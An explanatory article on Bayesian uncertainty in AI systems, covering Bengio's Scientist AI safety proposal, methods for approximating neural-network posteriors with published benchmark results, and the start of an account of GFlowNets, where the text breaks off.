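# Bayesian AI systems that track and report their own uncertainty, and the role of GFlowNets

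## Bayesian uncertainty and why it might make AI safer

A Bayesian AI system considers several explanations of its data, assigns each a probability, and revises those probabilities when new data arrive. Its answer to a question is also a probability, averaged over all the explanations. Statisticians have long worked this way on small problems. Since 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, and a growing group of collaborators have argued that very large neural networks could do the same for questions about the world in general. They argue that such AI would be safer than the systems companies now build. One tool they propose is the GFlowNet, a neural network that learns to generate candidate explanations, each with a probability proportional to its score.

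The case rests on a few ideas from probability theory, and one small example is enough to introduce them.

### Bayes' rule and a faulty machine

A machine in a factory has begun to vibrate, and the engineer can think of three causes: a loose mount, a clogged filter or a cracked shaft. Before looking at the vibration readings, she uses her experience of similar machines to give these causes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are called the prior probabilities, or the prior. She then works out how probable the readings would be under each cause and gets 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which are called the likelihoods. The likelihoods need not add up to one, because each is the probability of the same readings under a different cause.

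Bayes' rule combines the two. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

where P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over every hypothesis, here 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.24. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance of failure tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
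| Loose mount | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.1 |
| Clogged filter | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Cracked shaft | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

A crack fits the readings best, but loose mounts are so much more common that a loose mount is still the most probable cause.

The engineer wants to know whether the machine will fail tomorrow. The posterior predictive probability of failure is the average of the last column, weighted by the posterior: 0.42 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.33 × 0.9, or about 0.37. She would have estimated 0.1 from the most probable cause alone and 0.9 from the best-fitting cause alone. Either estimate would be correct if she were certain of that cause, but the readings leave her uncertain.

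Tomorrow's outcome then becomes new data. If the machine runs all day, the probability of a crack drops from 0.33 to about 0.05, and the predicted chance of failure the next day, under the same conditions, drops from 0.37 to 0.14. If the machine fails, the probability of a crack rises to about 0.82.

The engineer could base her prior on old machines, but nobody has a comparable record for theories of the world. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post of February 2024, Bengio suggests using a version of Occam's razor instead. Each hypothesis is written as a computer program, and its prior is proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. A hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival then has about a thousandth of the rival's prior. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in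 *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat the choice of language as an important question but do not settle it.

All three of the engineer's causes could also be wrong, for example if the fault is electrical. Statisticians call this misspecification. The posterior does not reveal the problem, because its probabilities always add up to one over whatever hypotheses are on the list. Bengio proposes placing no limit on the size or form of the hypotheses, so that the list contains a correct one, or at least the best that a human could conceive. This solves the problem only in theory, because a person or a neural network still has to find that hypothesis among infinitely many others.

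### Two kinds of uncertainty

The engineer's 0.37 combines aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing being predicted, with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. More evidence can reduce only the epistemic part. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

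One can separate the two kinds of uncertainty for the machine. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is about 0.23 when p is 0.37. If the engineer learned the true cause, the chance of failure would be either 0.1 or 0.9. The variance would be 0.09 in both cases, and this part is aleatoric. The other 0.14, roughly three fifths of the total, is epistemic, and she could remove it by opening the casing.

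If she must decide immediately whether to run the machine, the split makes no difference, and Bayesians often defend using a single probability for this reason. It matters when she can wait or investigate. She has reason to inspect the machine if the 37% risk stems from ignorance of the cause, but not if it is pure chance.

Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even the coin is a doubtful case, because someone with full knowledge of its physical state could predict the toss better than chance, and its uncertainty would then have turned from aleatoric into epistemic. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource. More data of the same kind would be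 one such resource, and a new kind of measurement another. A theorem in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the uncertainty is not random at all, no amount of data from the usual source reduces it, and a single observation of another kind removes it.

The machine example has a mild form of the same problem. The readings are equally likely whether the cause is a loose mount or a clogged filter, so the odds between the two stay at their prior value of five to three. Further readings that are equally likely under both causes will not change those odds. This is harmless only because the two causes carry the same risk of failure.

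Researchers disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critique of how they quantify uncertainty in language-model agents, shows this with a system left with two hypotheses, one under which an event is certain to happen and one under which it is certain not to. The system's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if measured by disagreement between the hypotheses, but close to zero if measured by the number of hypotheses left. Disagreement is the measure that matters for safety, because a system with only two hypotheses left can still be wrong about something fatal.

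### Calibration, coherence and scoring rules

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 70% should be true. A system is coherent if its probabilities are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. An engineer who assigns 0.37 to a failure tomorrow and 0.8 to no failure is incoherent, because the two must sum to 1, and we can check this without waiting to see what happens. Neither property implies the other, and a forecaster with an absurd prior can be coherent but wrong nearly every time.

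Calibrated forecasts can also be unhelpful. Suppose a third of the vibrating machines in a large factory have cracked shafts and fail with probability 0.9, while the rest fail with probability 0.1. Overall, about 37% fail. A forecaster who gives every machine a 37% chance of failure is calibrated, and so is a colleague who opens each casing and says 90% or 10%, but only the colleague can tell the foreman which machines to stop. Similarly, a warning system that gave every proposed action the same average risk of harm would be useless, because any threshold would let through all of the actions or none.

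Statisticians call the missing quality sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds of weather-like forecasting with four forecasters. One knew the current state of the atmosphere. Another, the "climatological" forecaster, ignored it and issued the long-run average distribution every time. The other two made deliberate errors. A standard check of calibration, a histogram that should be flat if the forecasts are ideal, was essentially flat for all four. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and comparing forecasters with a scoring rule.

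A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, so lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), the Brier score is (p − y)². The log score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

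Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty only by stating exactly what she believes. Under the Brier score, if she believes q and says p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. The engineer, who believes 0.37, expects a penalty of about 0.23 if she says so, 0.30 if she says 0.1 and 0.52 if she says 0.9. Under the log score (in natural logarithms), the figures are 0.66, 0.91 and 1.50. The log score is much harsher near certainty. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens incurs an infinite penalty, while the Brier score never exceeds one.

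Proper scores also reward sharpness. In the large factory, the forecaster who always says 37% averages a Brier score of 0.23, while the colleague who opens the casings averages a better 0.09. The 0.14 difference is the epistemic uncertainty from before. Proper scores cannot improve a belief about something whose outcome is never observed.

### Why one good explanation can be confidently wrong

That last limitation matters a good deal for AI because developers first train a language model to predict text by minimising its average log score over a dataset. This is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a probability model. Since a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, it is not obvious why the trained network should ever be overconfident.

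The score compares predictions only with outcomes in the data. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well and differ only about a situation that the data do not contain. Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the learner can then put all its belief in one of them without getting a worse score. If it does, and the other explanation is true, the network will be wrong in the new situation and give no sign of doubt.

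More data does not always resolve uncertainty. Bengio's February 2024 post draws on a result from the theory of causality: even infinite observational data can fit several causal models that only interventions could tell apart. For instance, records of two quantities that rise and fall together may fit "A causes B" and "B causes A" equally well. An AI asked to change A needs to know which is true.

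Bengio (2023) gave a toy example in a December 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. A robot must choose between two doors and has two equally likely theories about them. Under the first theory, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake if it goes left, and going right is neutral. If the robot picks one theory at random and acts on it, it has a one in four chance of killing people, because half the time it picks the second theory and goes left, and in half of those cases the first theory is true. A robot that considers both theories goes right, since that harms no one under either.

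The machine example also shows that forecasts based on a single explanation can be erratic. With the original numbers, the crack is the best-fitting cause and the forecast is 0.9. If the likelihood of the loose mount rises from 0.2 to 0.41, just above the crack's 0.4, the loose mount becomes the best-fitting cause and the forecast falls to 0.1. The posterior predictive falls only from 0.37 to 0.29.

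The argument shows that maximum likelihood permits overconfidence, not that it always produces it. As Bengio grants, a mixture of the plausible explanations would fit the data as well as any one of them, so a network might end up near the Bayesian average even though its objective does not require this. Confident errors do occur in practice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that wrongly labelled one test picture "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%. Such errors fit the argument, but they can have causes other than a neglected rival hypothesis. Averaging can also make a forecast worse. If the mount really is loose, 0.37 is a worse forecast than 0.1. The engineer accepts that loss because she does not know which explanation is right, and because a needless stop does far less harm than a broken shaft.

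### The safety proposal

Bengio first set out the proposal in *AI Scientists*, a blog post of 7 May 2023. It described one network that generates theories according to their posterior probability and a second that learns from the first to answer questions. The theory-generating network would have no goals and would not act in the world. Over the next year, further posts and a talk added the worry about confident error and a way of acting on it. The February 2025 paper gave the design its present name, Scientist AI, and described a system that estimates probabilities and does not pursue goals. In June of that year Bengio launched LawZero (2025), a nonprofit in Montréal, to build it. In the summer of 2026 the group published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Bengio summarized the idea in an interview with 80,000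 Hours by saying that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language summary of the safety case, LawZero states that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

That sentence packs together three claims, any one of which could fail while the others held.

The first is that a neural network can approximate the posterior. Nobody can list every theory of the world and calculate its probability, so the proposal depends on networks that sample good theories without listing them all. In 2023 Bengio wrote that such networks are guaranteed to converge toward the Bayesian answers as they grow and train for longer. The 2025 paper is more cautious about practice, noting that researchers had so far tried the methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for networks far smaller than the leading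 AI systems, and that scaling them up "remains to be shown". Errors in the approximation can also be hard to notice. If the network never proposes the cracked shaft, the average over the remaining causes is 0.1, which looks like a sound Bayesian estimate.

The second claim is that the system will report the posterior honestly. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define "honest" as calibrated, fair and non-strategic, meaning that the consequences of an answer do not influence it. An honest system can still be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. It must also report the probability that a statement is true rather than the probability that people would write it. Text alone gives a network far more direct evidence about what people would write than about what is true.

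The third claim is that these probabilities can prevent harm. The 2023 version rejects any action whose probability of causing major harm is above a tiny threshold that humans choose. The more cautious version in the February 2024 post checks whether the action does serious damage under any single plausible hypothesis. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones and none of them predicts harm, the action is safe. In the machine example, a limit of 0.2 on the risk of failure would stop the machine if the averaged forecast of 0.37 were used, but let it run if the forecast of 0.1 from the most probable cause were used. An engineer knows what counts as a failed shaft, but a safety rule written in ordinary language must first be turned into something that has a probability. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a later 2024 post by Bengio, lists how to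 do this among the open problems.

The following sections test these claims in turn, starting with the approximation of the posterior, because a system needs a good posterior before it can report its uncertainty honestly.

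## Approximating a posterior with neural networks, and where it fails

In most Bayesian work on neural networks, a hypothesis is a complete setting of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. A program can easily score one setting by running the network over the training data, multiplying together the probabilities it gives to the correct answers, and multiplying the result by the prior, typically a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. Turning that score into a probability is hard because Bayes' rule divides it by P(D), the sum of the scores of all possible settings. For the engineer with the vibrating machine, that sum had only three terms, one for each cause. A tiny network with a thousand weights, each limited to ten values, has 10^1000 settings. Language models have billions of weights that vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral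 that nobody can solve. The posterior predictive is an average over the same settings, so it has the same problem.

Practical methods therefore average over only about four to several hundred settings, which are meant to represent the rest. The methods differ mainly in how they find these settings.

### Five ways to approximate the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo walks from one hypothesis to another. The engineer's three causes have scores (prior times likelihood) of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.08. Suppose the walk is at the cracked shaft, which has 0.08, and the method randomly picks the loose mount, which has 0.10, as the possible next step. The walk moves there because the score is higher. If it were at the loose mount and the method picked the cracked shaft, it would move with probability 0.08/0.10, or 80%. P(D) isn't needed because it cancels out of the ratio. Over a long walk, the shares of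 time spent at the three causes approach their posterior probabilities of 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33.

In a large network, a random step almost always leads to a worse setting. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) instead follows the slope of the score, simulating a particle that slides over its surface. It needs the score and its slope over the whole dataset, and it returns weight settings that, in the limit of a long run, are exact samples from the posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on a small image classifier, using 512 of Google's AI chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps, with a pass over all the training data at every step, and the full run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They acknowledge that the run could still have missed a region containing most of the posterior probability.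 Variants that need less computation estimate the slope from a small batch of data and skip the accept-or-reject step, which biases the samples.

Variational inference replaces the walk with an optimisation. The researcher picks a simple family of distributions q, often an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the centres and widths to maximise the evidence lower bound:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log P(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ P(w))

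The first term is the average log-likelihood of weights w drawn from q, so it is high when those weights fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/P) under q, which grows as q moves away from the prior. Maximising this quantity brings q closer to the posterior because of an identity:

log P(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ P(w | D))

The left-hand side does not depend on q, so any increase in the first term on the right must reduce the second, the divergence between q and the posterior. We can therefore reduce this divergence without computing the posterior or P(D).

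The machine example shows a weakness of this objective. Here log P(D) is log 0.24, or −1.43. A q that covers only the loose mount and the clogged filter can reach log 0.16, or −1.83. Omitting the cracked shaft therefore lowers the objective by only about 0.4, yet it reduces the forecast of failure from 0.37 to 0.1. If q had included a cause that the posterior rules out completely, the penalty would have been infinite. The objective penalises missing possibilities lightly and superfluous ones heavily, but a system meant to notice unlikely dangers needs the opposite. The method is attractive because it takes little computation. Training has to fit a width as well as a centre for each weight, and a forecast takes several passes through the network instead of one.

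The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It measures how sharply the score falls as each weight moves away from its trained value, and fits a bell curve with the same peak and curvature. Weights that strongly affect the fit get a narrow range, while weights that hardly affect it keep nearly their prior range. A full table of curvatures has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a million weights, so practical versions store a compressed summary. The approximation leaves out any other peaks in the space of weights.

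Dropout requires even less computation. Many developers already use it during training, switching off a random fraction of a network's units so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. If they leave dropout on when the network answers questions, each pass gives a slightly different answer. Averaging ten passes resembles averaging over ten settings of the weights, and under some assumptions it is a form of variational inference. This requires no extra training, only the additional passes.

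A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. The developer must train and run every network, then average their predictions. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues write in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) that this in principle samples from the true posterior. That overstates the method's accuracy, because training pushes each network towards a peak of the posterior, whereas a true sample would usually lie some way off it. However, Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles, though introduced as a non-Bayesian method, made predictions closer to those of HMC than standard variational inference did.

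All of these methods can miss unlikely hypotheses when they draw few samples. If the hypotheses that predict a disaster together have 1% of the posterior probability, ten perfect samples will include none of them about 90% of the time. A system would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing a hypothesis with a probability of one in a thousand at least once. This matters for Bengio's proposal to block actions whose risk exceeds a tiny threshold.

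### Weights and theories

No single weight in a neural network stands for a claim such as "the shaft is cracked", and a person who inspected a sample of the weights could not tell which explanation it contained. Different weights can also produce the same predictions. If a programmer swaps two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, the weights change but the network computes exactly the same thing. Ten units can be arranged in about 3.6 million equivalent orders. Izmailov and colleagues saw the practical effect when they compared separate HMC runs, which agreed closely on most predictions even though some of the individual weights had clearly different distributions.

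The Scientist AI programme of Bengio and colleagues aims to produce a posterior over explicit hypotheses, so that a reader could check a theory, object to it or notice that an obvious rival is missing. Methods that rely on gradients and Gaussian approximations don't work on hypotheses such as "loose mount" and "cracked shaft", because there is no gradual path from one to the other. GFlowNets address that case through amortised inference, in which developers train a network once and it then proposes hypotheses without starting the computation afresh for each question.

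Most experimental evidence on Bayesian deep learning concerns network weights, so it bears only indirectly on the Scientist AI design. It can still be used to test the design's assumption that a system's probabilities become more trustworthy as it gets closer to the posterior.

### Is the true posterior any good?

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) suggested that the answer was no. The researchers sampled the posteriors of two networks, one that classified small photographs and one that judged whether film reviews were positive. They also tried "cold" versions of the posterior, which raise every score to the power 1/T for a temperature T below one. At T = 0.1, this is like counting the data ten times. In the engineer's case, it would raise the probability of a loose mount from 0.42 to 0.90 and cut the forecast of failure from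 0.37 to 0.18.

Such counting improved predictions, though Bayes' rule does not justify it. On the photographs, the true posterior at T = 1 predicted worse than a single ordinary network, and performance improved greatly at temperatures below 0.1. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also reviewed earlier papers and found that many had used cooled posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake. They questioned the value of approximating a posterior more accurately if it predicts badly.

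Izmailov and colleagues largely answered this objection with their HMC experiments in 2021. Using the same two kinds of network, they found that the uncooled posterior beat both a single network and a deep ensemble. They traced most of the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. The effect disappeared when they switched augmentation off in the 2020 code. The copies give the network more information than the likelihood formula accounts for, and cooling may partly compensate for that difference.

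They then tested the photograph classifier on corrupted images, which are blurred or noisy versions of pictures like those in its training data. The table gives each method's accuracy on these images and how often it chose the same answer as HMC on clean images.

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between runs) |
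| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Small-batch Monte Carlo | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

The method that approximated the posterior most closely performed best on clean images and worst on corrupted ones. Its log scores on corrupted images were also poor, so its predictions were not uncertain enough to offset its errors.

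A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), explains why. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Consider a network trained on handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black, stored as zeros. The weights that multiply those zeros have no effect on any training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and each sample from the posterior gives them random values. If noise brightens the corners of a new image, these random weights send meaningless signals to the rest of the network. Ordinary training avoids this because its penalty on large weights has already pushed the unused ones to zero.

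The same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs is constant in the training data. On heavily pixelated photographs, a Bayesian average scored 44%, compared with 69% for a single network trained with the same prior. Izmailov and colleagues improved the results with a new prior that keeps weights small in directions in which the training data do not vary.

This result is a problem for the argument that a system should keep every explanation the data permit. The HMC average included them all, but most were arbitrary ones that any engineer would dismiss. HMC was slightly better than a deep ensemble at the related task of detecting that an image came from a different dataset. Averaging over hypotheses may therefore help a system decline unfamiliar questions even where it does not help answer them.

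### Bayesian adapters for language models

Nobody can run HMC on a large language model, and even the less demanding approximations take a lot of computation when applied to all its weights. Researchers have therefore turned to the adapters used in fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 W₀ has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together might have 65,536. Bayesian versions of LoRA approximate a posterior over only the entries of B and A.

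Their main alternative is temperature scaling, which is not Bayesian. It divides a trained model's raw scores for the possible answers by a single number T, chosen to give the best probabilities on questions held back from training. This temperature is unrelated to cold posteriors. With T = 2, a confidence of 95% in one of two answers becomes 81%. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so the accuracy stays the same.

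Researchers compare the methods by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They calculate it by sorting answers into bins by confidence, measuring the gap in each bin, and weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Samplawski and colleagues measured it for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on sentences with a missing word (WinoGrande). BLoB (2024) and ScalaBL (2025) are variational methods. Each cell gives accuracy and then calibration error, both in percent.

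| Method | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande, 640 training examples | WinoGrande, 10,234 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.2 / 7.9 | 76.0 / 22.7 | 85.9 / 5.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.2 / 2.8 | 76.0 / 12.6 | 85.9 / 5.8 |
| Dropout | 91.3 / 7.9 | 75.9 / 22.5 | 85.7 / 5.3 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 91.7 / 6.5 | 76.0 / 19.8 | 85.2 / 5.2 |
| Laplace | 87.9 / 42.9 | 76.0 / 18.9 | 85.9 / 2.3 |
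| BLoB | 91.7 / 3.0 | 77.1 / 10.8 | 85.0 / 3.5 |
| ScalaBL | 92.2 / 3.6 | 76.1 / 12.5 | 82.5 / 2.3 |

The variational adapters are much better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning when training data are scarce. Temperature scaling, which adjusts one number, nearly matches them on the smaller WinoGrande set and beats them on ARC-Challenge. With 10,234 examples the differences shrink to a few points, and ScalaBL improves calibration but loses more than three points of accuracy. The ensemble does surprisingly badly, perhaps because its ten members share a pretrained model and a training set and so make the same mistakes. The benchmark concludes that temperature scaling is probably the simpler choice for anyone who only needs a well-calibrated classifier.

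Bayesian adapters look stronger in *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which draws the adapter's entries from a more flexible distribution than a bell curve. On the 640-example WinoGrande task, with the older Llama-2-7B model, its calibration error was 4.9%, compared with 30.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, 25.2% for an ensemble, 12.8% for temperature scaling and 9.4% for BLoB. It also had the highest accuracy, at 70.9%, compared with 67.0% for temperature scaling and 66.7% for the ensemble. The ensemble used snapshots from a single training run, which makes it a weaker baseline than separately trained networks. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling was better calibrated, with an error of 4.6% compared with 9.2% for the new method. Training took about 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and producing an answer by averaging four samples took 2.8 times as long.

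The improvement also held for larger models. On competition mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method had a calibration error of 6.3%, compared with 8.9% for temperature scaling, and accuracy was nearly the same.

A safety system also has to handle questions unlike those in its training data. This is a problem for temperature scaling, because someone must choose T using questions with known answers, and there are none for unprecedented disasters. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on elementary science questions and then tested it on other subjects. On law, every method got about 37% or 38% of the questions right, but the calibration error was 35.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, 32.1% for the ensemble, 22.7% for temperature scaling and 16.5% for the new adapter. On engineering, temperature scaling did better than the new adapter, with an error of 16.1% compared with 20.4%.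 Even the lower errors are much larger than one would want in a system that must distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

Samplawski and colleagues tried another kind of change by adding noise to the radiology images in a medical question-answering test, and accuracy fell for every method. The model with ordinary fine-tuning still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers, while the models with Bayesian adapters became less confident, as did the temperature-scaled model.

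Bayesian methods helped most clearly when the model's uncertainty determined which examples it was trained on next. The experimenters started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly added the ten on which the sampled adapters disagreed most. Such disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace earned better log scores than the single-setting methods, which could choose examples only by their total uncertainty. Temperature scaling can lower a model's confidence on all examples, but it cannot identify which of its uncertainty is epistemic.

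Combining low-rank Bayesian networks with ensembling may work better than using either alone. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), a single low-rank Bayesian network that classified the sentiment of sentences had a calibration error of about 15%. An ensemble of five such networks had an error of 5%, slightly below the 7% of an ordinary deep ensemble, but the 5% figure came from only one run.

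None of these adapters represents uncertainty about the pretrained weights, which contain most of what a language model has learned about the world. The posterior covers only a small correction to the model, with the pretrained weights held fixed. If the pretrained model is confidently wrong about something, every sample from the adapter may repeat the mistake.

### Poor approximation, bad prior, missing hypothesis

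A Bayesian probability can be wrong for three reasons, each with its own remedy. One is a poor approximation of the posterior, which more computation or a better method can help correct. This may explain why the Laplace approximation had a calibration error of 43% on ARC-Challenge, while two other approximations to a similar posterior stayed below 4%.

A bad prior can cause failure even when the space of weights contains a good solution. In the corrupted-image experiments, ordinary training found such a solution, but the prior gave too much probability to bad ones. More computation does not fix this and can make it worse. Izmailov and colleagues noticed that among the small-batch Monte Carlo methods, too, the variants whose predictions were closest to HMC's did worse on corrupted images.

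The third possibility is misspecification, in which the true hypothesis is missing from the list. Suppose the machine has an electrical fault that makes it fail at random on half of all days, but the engineer's list contains only causes with a daily failure rate of 0.1 or 0.9. Each failure multiplies the odds of a crack by nine, and each quiet day divides them by nine. After 100 days, she could easily have seen 54 failures and 46 quiet days. The eight extra failures multiply the odds by 9⁸, or about 43 million. She is now practically certain that the shaft is cracked and forecasts failure at 0.9, although the 0.37 she forecast when she was still uncertain was closer to the true rate of 0.5. If quiet days had outnumbered failures by a few, she would have been practically certain that the shaft was not cracked.

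*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, 2017) describes a subtler failure. The hypotheses included the right curve through a set of data points, along with many needlessly complicated ones. The only error was the model's assumption that all points were equally noisy, when about half lay exactly on the true curve and the others scattered around it. As data accumulated, the posterior shifted towards ever more complicated curves that predicted worse, rather than settling on the right curve as one would expect.

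No single curve in the model could represent uneven noise, but a mixture of bad curves could imitate it, because the curves matched one another where the data were exact and differed elsewhere. The mixture therefore had a better log score than the best single curve. Bayes' rule gives more weight to curves that improve the mixture's score, so the bad curves gained weight.

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose, SafeBayes, discounts the evidence. It raises the likelihood to a power η between zero and one:

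P_η(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H)^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0.5 each observation counts as half an observation. To choose η, the method tries several values, predicting each observation from the ones before it. It keeps the value for which individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict best. Scoring the draws one at a time removes the advantage that a mixture of bad curves has over its members.

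For the engineer with the electrical fault, η = 0.05 would give a forecast of 0.54 after the same 100 days. But if her list had been complete, she would have needed twenty times as much data to reach a given certainty with the same discount. SafeBayes makes the opposite adjustment to a cold posterior, which counts each observation several times. No fixed adjustment can be right for both situations, so a system would have to find out which one it was in.

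### Can language and code express the missing hypothesis?

Bengio's answer to misspecification is an unlimited list of hypotheses. This relies on programs being able to express any theory whose predictions a computer could calculate. The 2026 version of Scientist AI works with true-or-false statements in natural language, which Bengio and colleagues take to include mathematics and code. An electrical fault is easy to state in such a language, even if the engineer did not think of it.

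A prior that favours short programs would also help with the dead pixels. A program that multiplies each black corner pixel by its own arbitrary number must spell those numbers out. With a hundred pixels and eight bits for each number, it would be 800 bits longer than a program that ignores the corners, and a prior of 2^(−L) would make it 2^800 times less probable. The bell-curve prior on weights has no such preference for leaving things out. (Simplicity has a possible danger of its own, since it might favour manipulative hypotheses.)

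No machine can compute an exact posterior over all programs, because some programs never finish running and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. Even very short programs are too numerous to score, since there are about 2 × 10^90 strings of just 300 bits.

A simplicity prior can also delay the discovery of a complicated truth. Suppose a true theory is 1,000 bits longer than its rival and correctly assigns 90% probability to events to which the rival assigns 50%. Each observation favours the true theory by about half a bit on average, so it takes roughly 1,900 observations to make up for the difference in length. That many observations are easy to collect for everyday events, but not for wars or pandemics.

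If the neural network never proposes a theory, that theory is missing from the calculation even though the language can express it. This is approximation error rather than misspecification, so more computation can reduce it, but an observer can't tell the two apart. The engineer's forecast is equally wrong whether the language can't describe the electrical fault or the network never proposes it.

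Bengio and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their 2026 safety case, including that the posterior can be wrong and that limited computation restricts how closely a network can match it. They write that a network's direct answers may be "brittle out of distribution", and they add a second component, the Explainer, to work through explicit hypotheses when a quick answer is not enough. They argued in 2025 that more computing power would bring the system ever closer to the posterior, but as the corrupted images illustrate, the posterior itself also has to be good.

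The safety case measures danger against the posterior's predictions and does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The guarantee would not cover a system that approves a harmful action because neither it nor anyone else had found the right explanation.

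## How a GFlowNet learns to sample in proportion to a reward

A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece, choosing each piece at random. Training adjusts the odds of those choices until the chance of producing an object is proportional to its score. Emmanuel Bengio, Jain, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the method for drug discovery in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021). Chemists who can test only a few hundred molecules want a varied batch, because the computer's scores are rough and the top-scoring molecule may fail in the laboratory.

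Each finished object x has a positive score R(x), its reward, and the program should draw x with probability

P(x) = R(x) / Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects. Scoring one molecule is easy, but their task had up to 10^16 of them, so nobody could add up the scores to get Z.

The same problem arises in Bayes' rule. If x is a hypothesis and its reward R(x) is its prior times its likelihood, then Z is P(D) and R(x)/Z is the posterior. For the vibrating machine, a well-trained GFlowNet would sample each cause roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, so the loose mount would make up about 42% of the samples. The method needs only the reward of each finished hypothesis.

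### Splitting a flow

For example, a GFlowNet might build the two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, which have rewards 1, 1, 2 and 4. The rewards sum to Z = 8, so a correct sampler produces 11 half the time. The GFlowNet starts with an empty string and appends one bit at a time. Each string, finished or not, is a state. Appending a bit is an action, and a full route from the empty string to a finished one is a trajectory.

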